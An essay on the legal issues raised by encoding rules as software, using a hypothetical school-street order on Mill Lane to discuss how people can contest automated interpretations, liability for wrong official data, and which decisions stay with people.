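An encoded rule with no legal force can still determine what happens to people. Diver distinguishes legality from legalism in *The impact of code-driven legal technologies*. Under legalism, rules are commands that citizens simply obey. Legality also gives people procedures for interpreting and challenging a rule, so that they help decide what it means for them. A rule written in words has no effect until someone interprets it, which leaves room to dispute its meaning, whereas self-executing code can take effect before anyone has interpreted the rule.

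Denmark's property tax shows how automation can reduce the chance to object. In September 2023 the government began issuing preliminary valuations produced by digital models, in a system that covers about 2.3 million owners. Many of the valuations were plainly wrong. Gøtze reports that a preliminary valuation could affect an owner's tax bill immediately, but the owner had no right to complain until the final valuation arrived.

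An autonomous vehicle can make an interpretation of a rule even harder to challenge. Suppose a resident of the corner house on Church Road owns a driverless car whose software applies the "access to premises" exception only to Mill Lane addresses. At 08:40 the car will not take the resident to the garage, which opens onto the lane. A human driver could enter, receive a penalty and persuade an adjudicator that the exception applied. The resident has no penalty or official decision to appeal against. If every car uses the same cautious reading, a tribunal may never hear the case, and the software company's guess will determine in practice who can drive into the lane.

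Supporters of Rules as Code reply that software already applies the law, using interpretations that outsiders cannot see. Diver quotes Waddington, the Jersey drafter, who is interested in "the less glamorous ways in which computers are already handling law". Waddington's coding would guide people to the right questions instead of making decisions for them. Tom Barraclough told Law School Policy Review's panel that he had helped people with claims against New Zealand's government and had seen large official systems apply badly drafted law in unprincipled ways. Publishing the code, with a record of each interpretive choice, would give such people something to challenge.

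The reply is strong where secret software is already in use. A published encoding would have made it easier to challenge the French income tax program or Pennsylvania's benefits website. Diver does not really dispute this, and accepts that some forms of Rules as Code could strengthen legal protection. The disagreement is about how encodings will be used once they exist. Barraclough also thinks that Rules as Code systems will have to automate human work to justify their cost. If he is right, an encoding that Waddington designed as a guide may end up being used to make decisions, because that is the use somebody will pay for.

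Pasquale (2019), in *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines*, imagines a red-light camera system that deducts fines directly from motorists' bank accounts, with no appeal. He argues that this merely shifts responsibility from officials and judges to the people who write the code, though some would call it the rule of law without human bias. He also argues that a particular person must be responsible for explaining each interpretation. On this view, the company behind the resident's car would name someone who can explain its reading of "access to premises" and change it. The council should also accept questions about the order from people who have received no penalty, and neither step would need new technology.

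### Who answers for wrong official data

Suppose the council's calendar marks a school day as a holiday. The van relies on it, enters Mill Lane at 08:40 and injures a child. No statute seems to deal specifically with vehicles that follow wrong official data, so a court would have to apply more general law.

The child's claim is the easiest part. Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer pays for injuries that an insured automated vehicle causes while driving itself, and can then claim against whoever was responsible. The family does not have to find out whether the calendar or the software was at fault. Dutch law reaches a similar result by requiring the owner of a motor vehicle to compensate an injured pedestrian unless the accident was due to force majeure, an event beyond the owner's control. Dutch courts seldom accept that plea. They do not accept it for a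 technical defect in the vehicle, and probably would not accept it for a bad data feed.

The manufacturer may also be liable. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. As Blycha and colleagues note, whether a product is defective under the directive depends partly on its reasonably foreseeable use and its ability to go on learning after sale. A continuous supply of traffic data can count as part of the product, but the directive's recitals exclude information as such. A court would have to decide whether a false school day is part of the product or only information, and whether the manufacturer controlled a calendar that came from the council.

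An operator cannot avoid liability by blaming the van. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. Blaming the council for a calendar mistake is more plausible, but Blycha and colleagues point out that negligence depends on whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not on exactly how it happened. An operator that knows calendars contain mistakes will find it hard to argue that one was unforeseeable.

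The order still applied whatever the calendar showed, but any penalty for entering the lane is a separate matter. English courts have generally treated wrong official advice as a reason for leniency rather than a defence. Canadian law recognises a defence of officially induced error for people who reasonably rely on mistaken legal advice from the appropriate official. It is unclear whether reading a data feed would count as receiving advice, and a wrong date is more a mistake of fact than of law.

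The remaining question is whether the operator or its insurer can recover money from the council. Louis de Koker, another contributor to the Australian response, argues that an agency should formally accept responsibility for errors in its code and settle in advance who will pay to correct them. He cites *Pintarich* as a case in which an agency adopted a technology and then refused to be bound by its mistake.

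Property law in England and Wales offers a better model. Under section 10 of the Local Land Charges Act 1975, a charge on land still binds the buyer even if an official search failed to reveal it, but the buyer can claim compensation for the loss. Traffic records could work the same way. The order would remain binding, so a typing error could not open a school street to traffic, and the council would compensate operators who had relied on its record. An unlimited duty to pay might discourage councils from publishing anything, so Parliament would probably have to cap it. Parliament could also require operators to report errors they notice, since their vans may be the first to encounter them.

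### The decisions left to people

For the Mill Lane order, people still have to make at least these decisions:

| Decision | Who makes it | Before the van acts? |
|---|---|---|
| Which exceptions to write down and which choices to leave to officials | The drafter, on instructions from the council | Yes |
| Whether the digital record matches the order | A council traffic officer | Yes, and again after every amendment |
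| What "access to premises" means for a Church Road garage | The operator's lawyer, until a tribunal rules | Yes |
| What to do when the calendar is missing, and when to swerve over a solid line | A named manager at the operator | Yes |
| Whether to let this van in now | The constable | Yes, but only seconds before |
| Whether to penalise an unlawful entry | A council enforcement officer or the police | No, though they can publish a policy |
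| Whether to suspend the vehicle's authorisation | The minister | No |
| Whether necessity excused a breach | A judge or magistrate | No |
| What the exception finally means | An adjudicator, or a judge if the case goes further | Usually not |

The operator's decisions are provisional. If an adjudicator disagrees with the fleet's reading of "access to premises", the operator's lawyer has to change it. The manager who sets the conditions for an emergency swerve is likewise predicting what a court would excuse. Both should record their reasons and the date, because a court will want to know what the company knew at the time.

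Only the constable's decision has to reach the van while it is on the road. If the van cannot determine whether a signal is meant for it, a remote worker can ask the constable through the van's loudspeaker and pass on the answer. The worker has no power to decide in the constable's place, even if the constable is too busy to reply.
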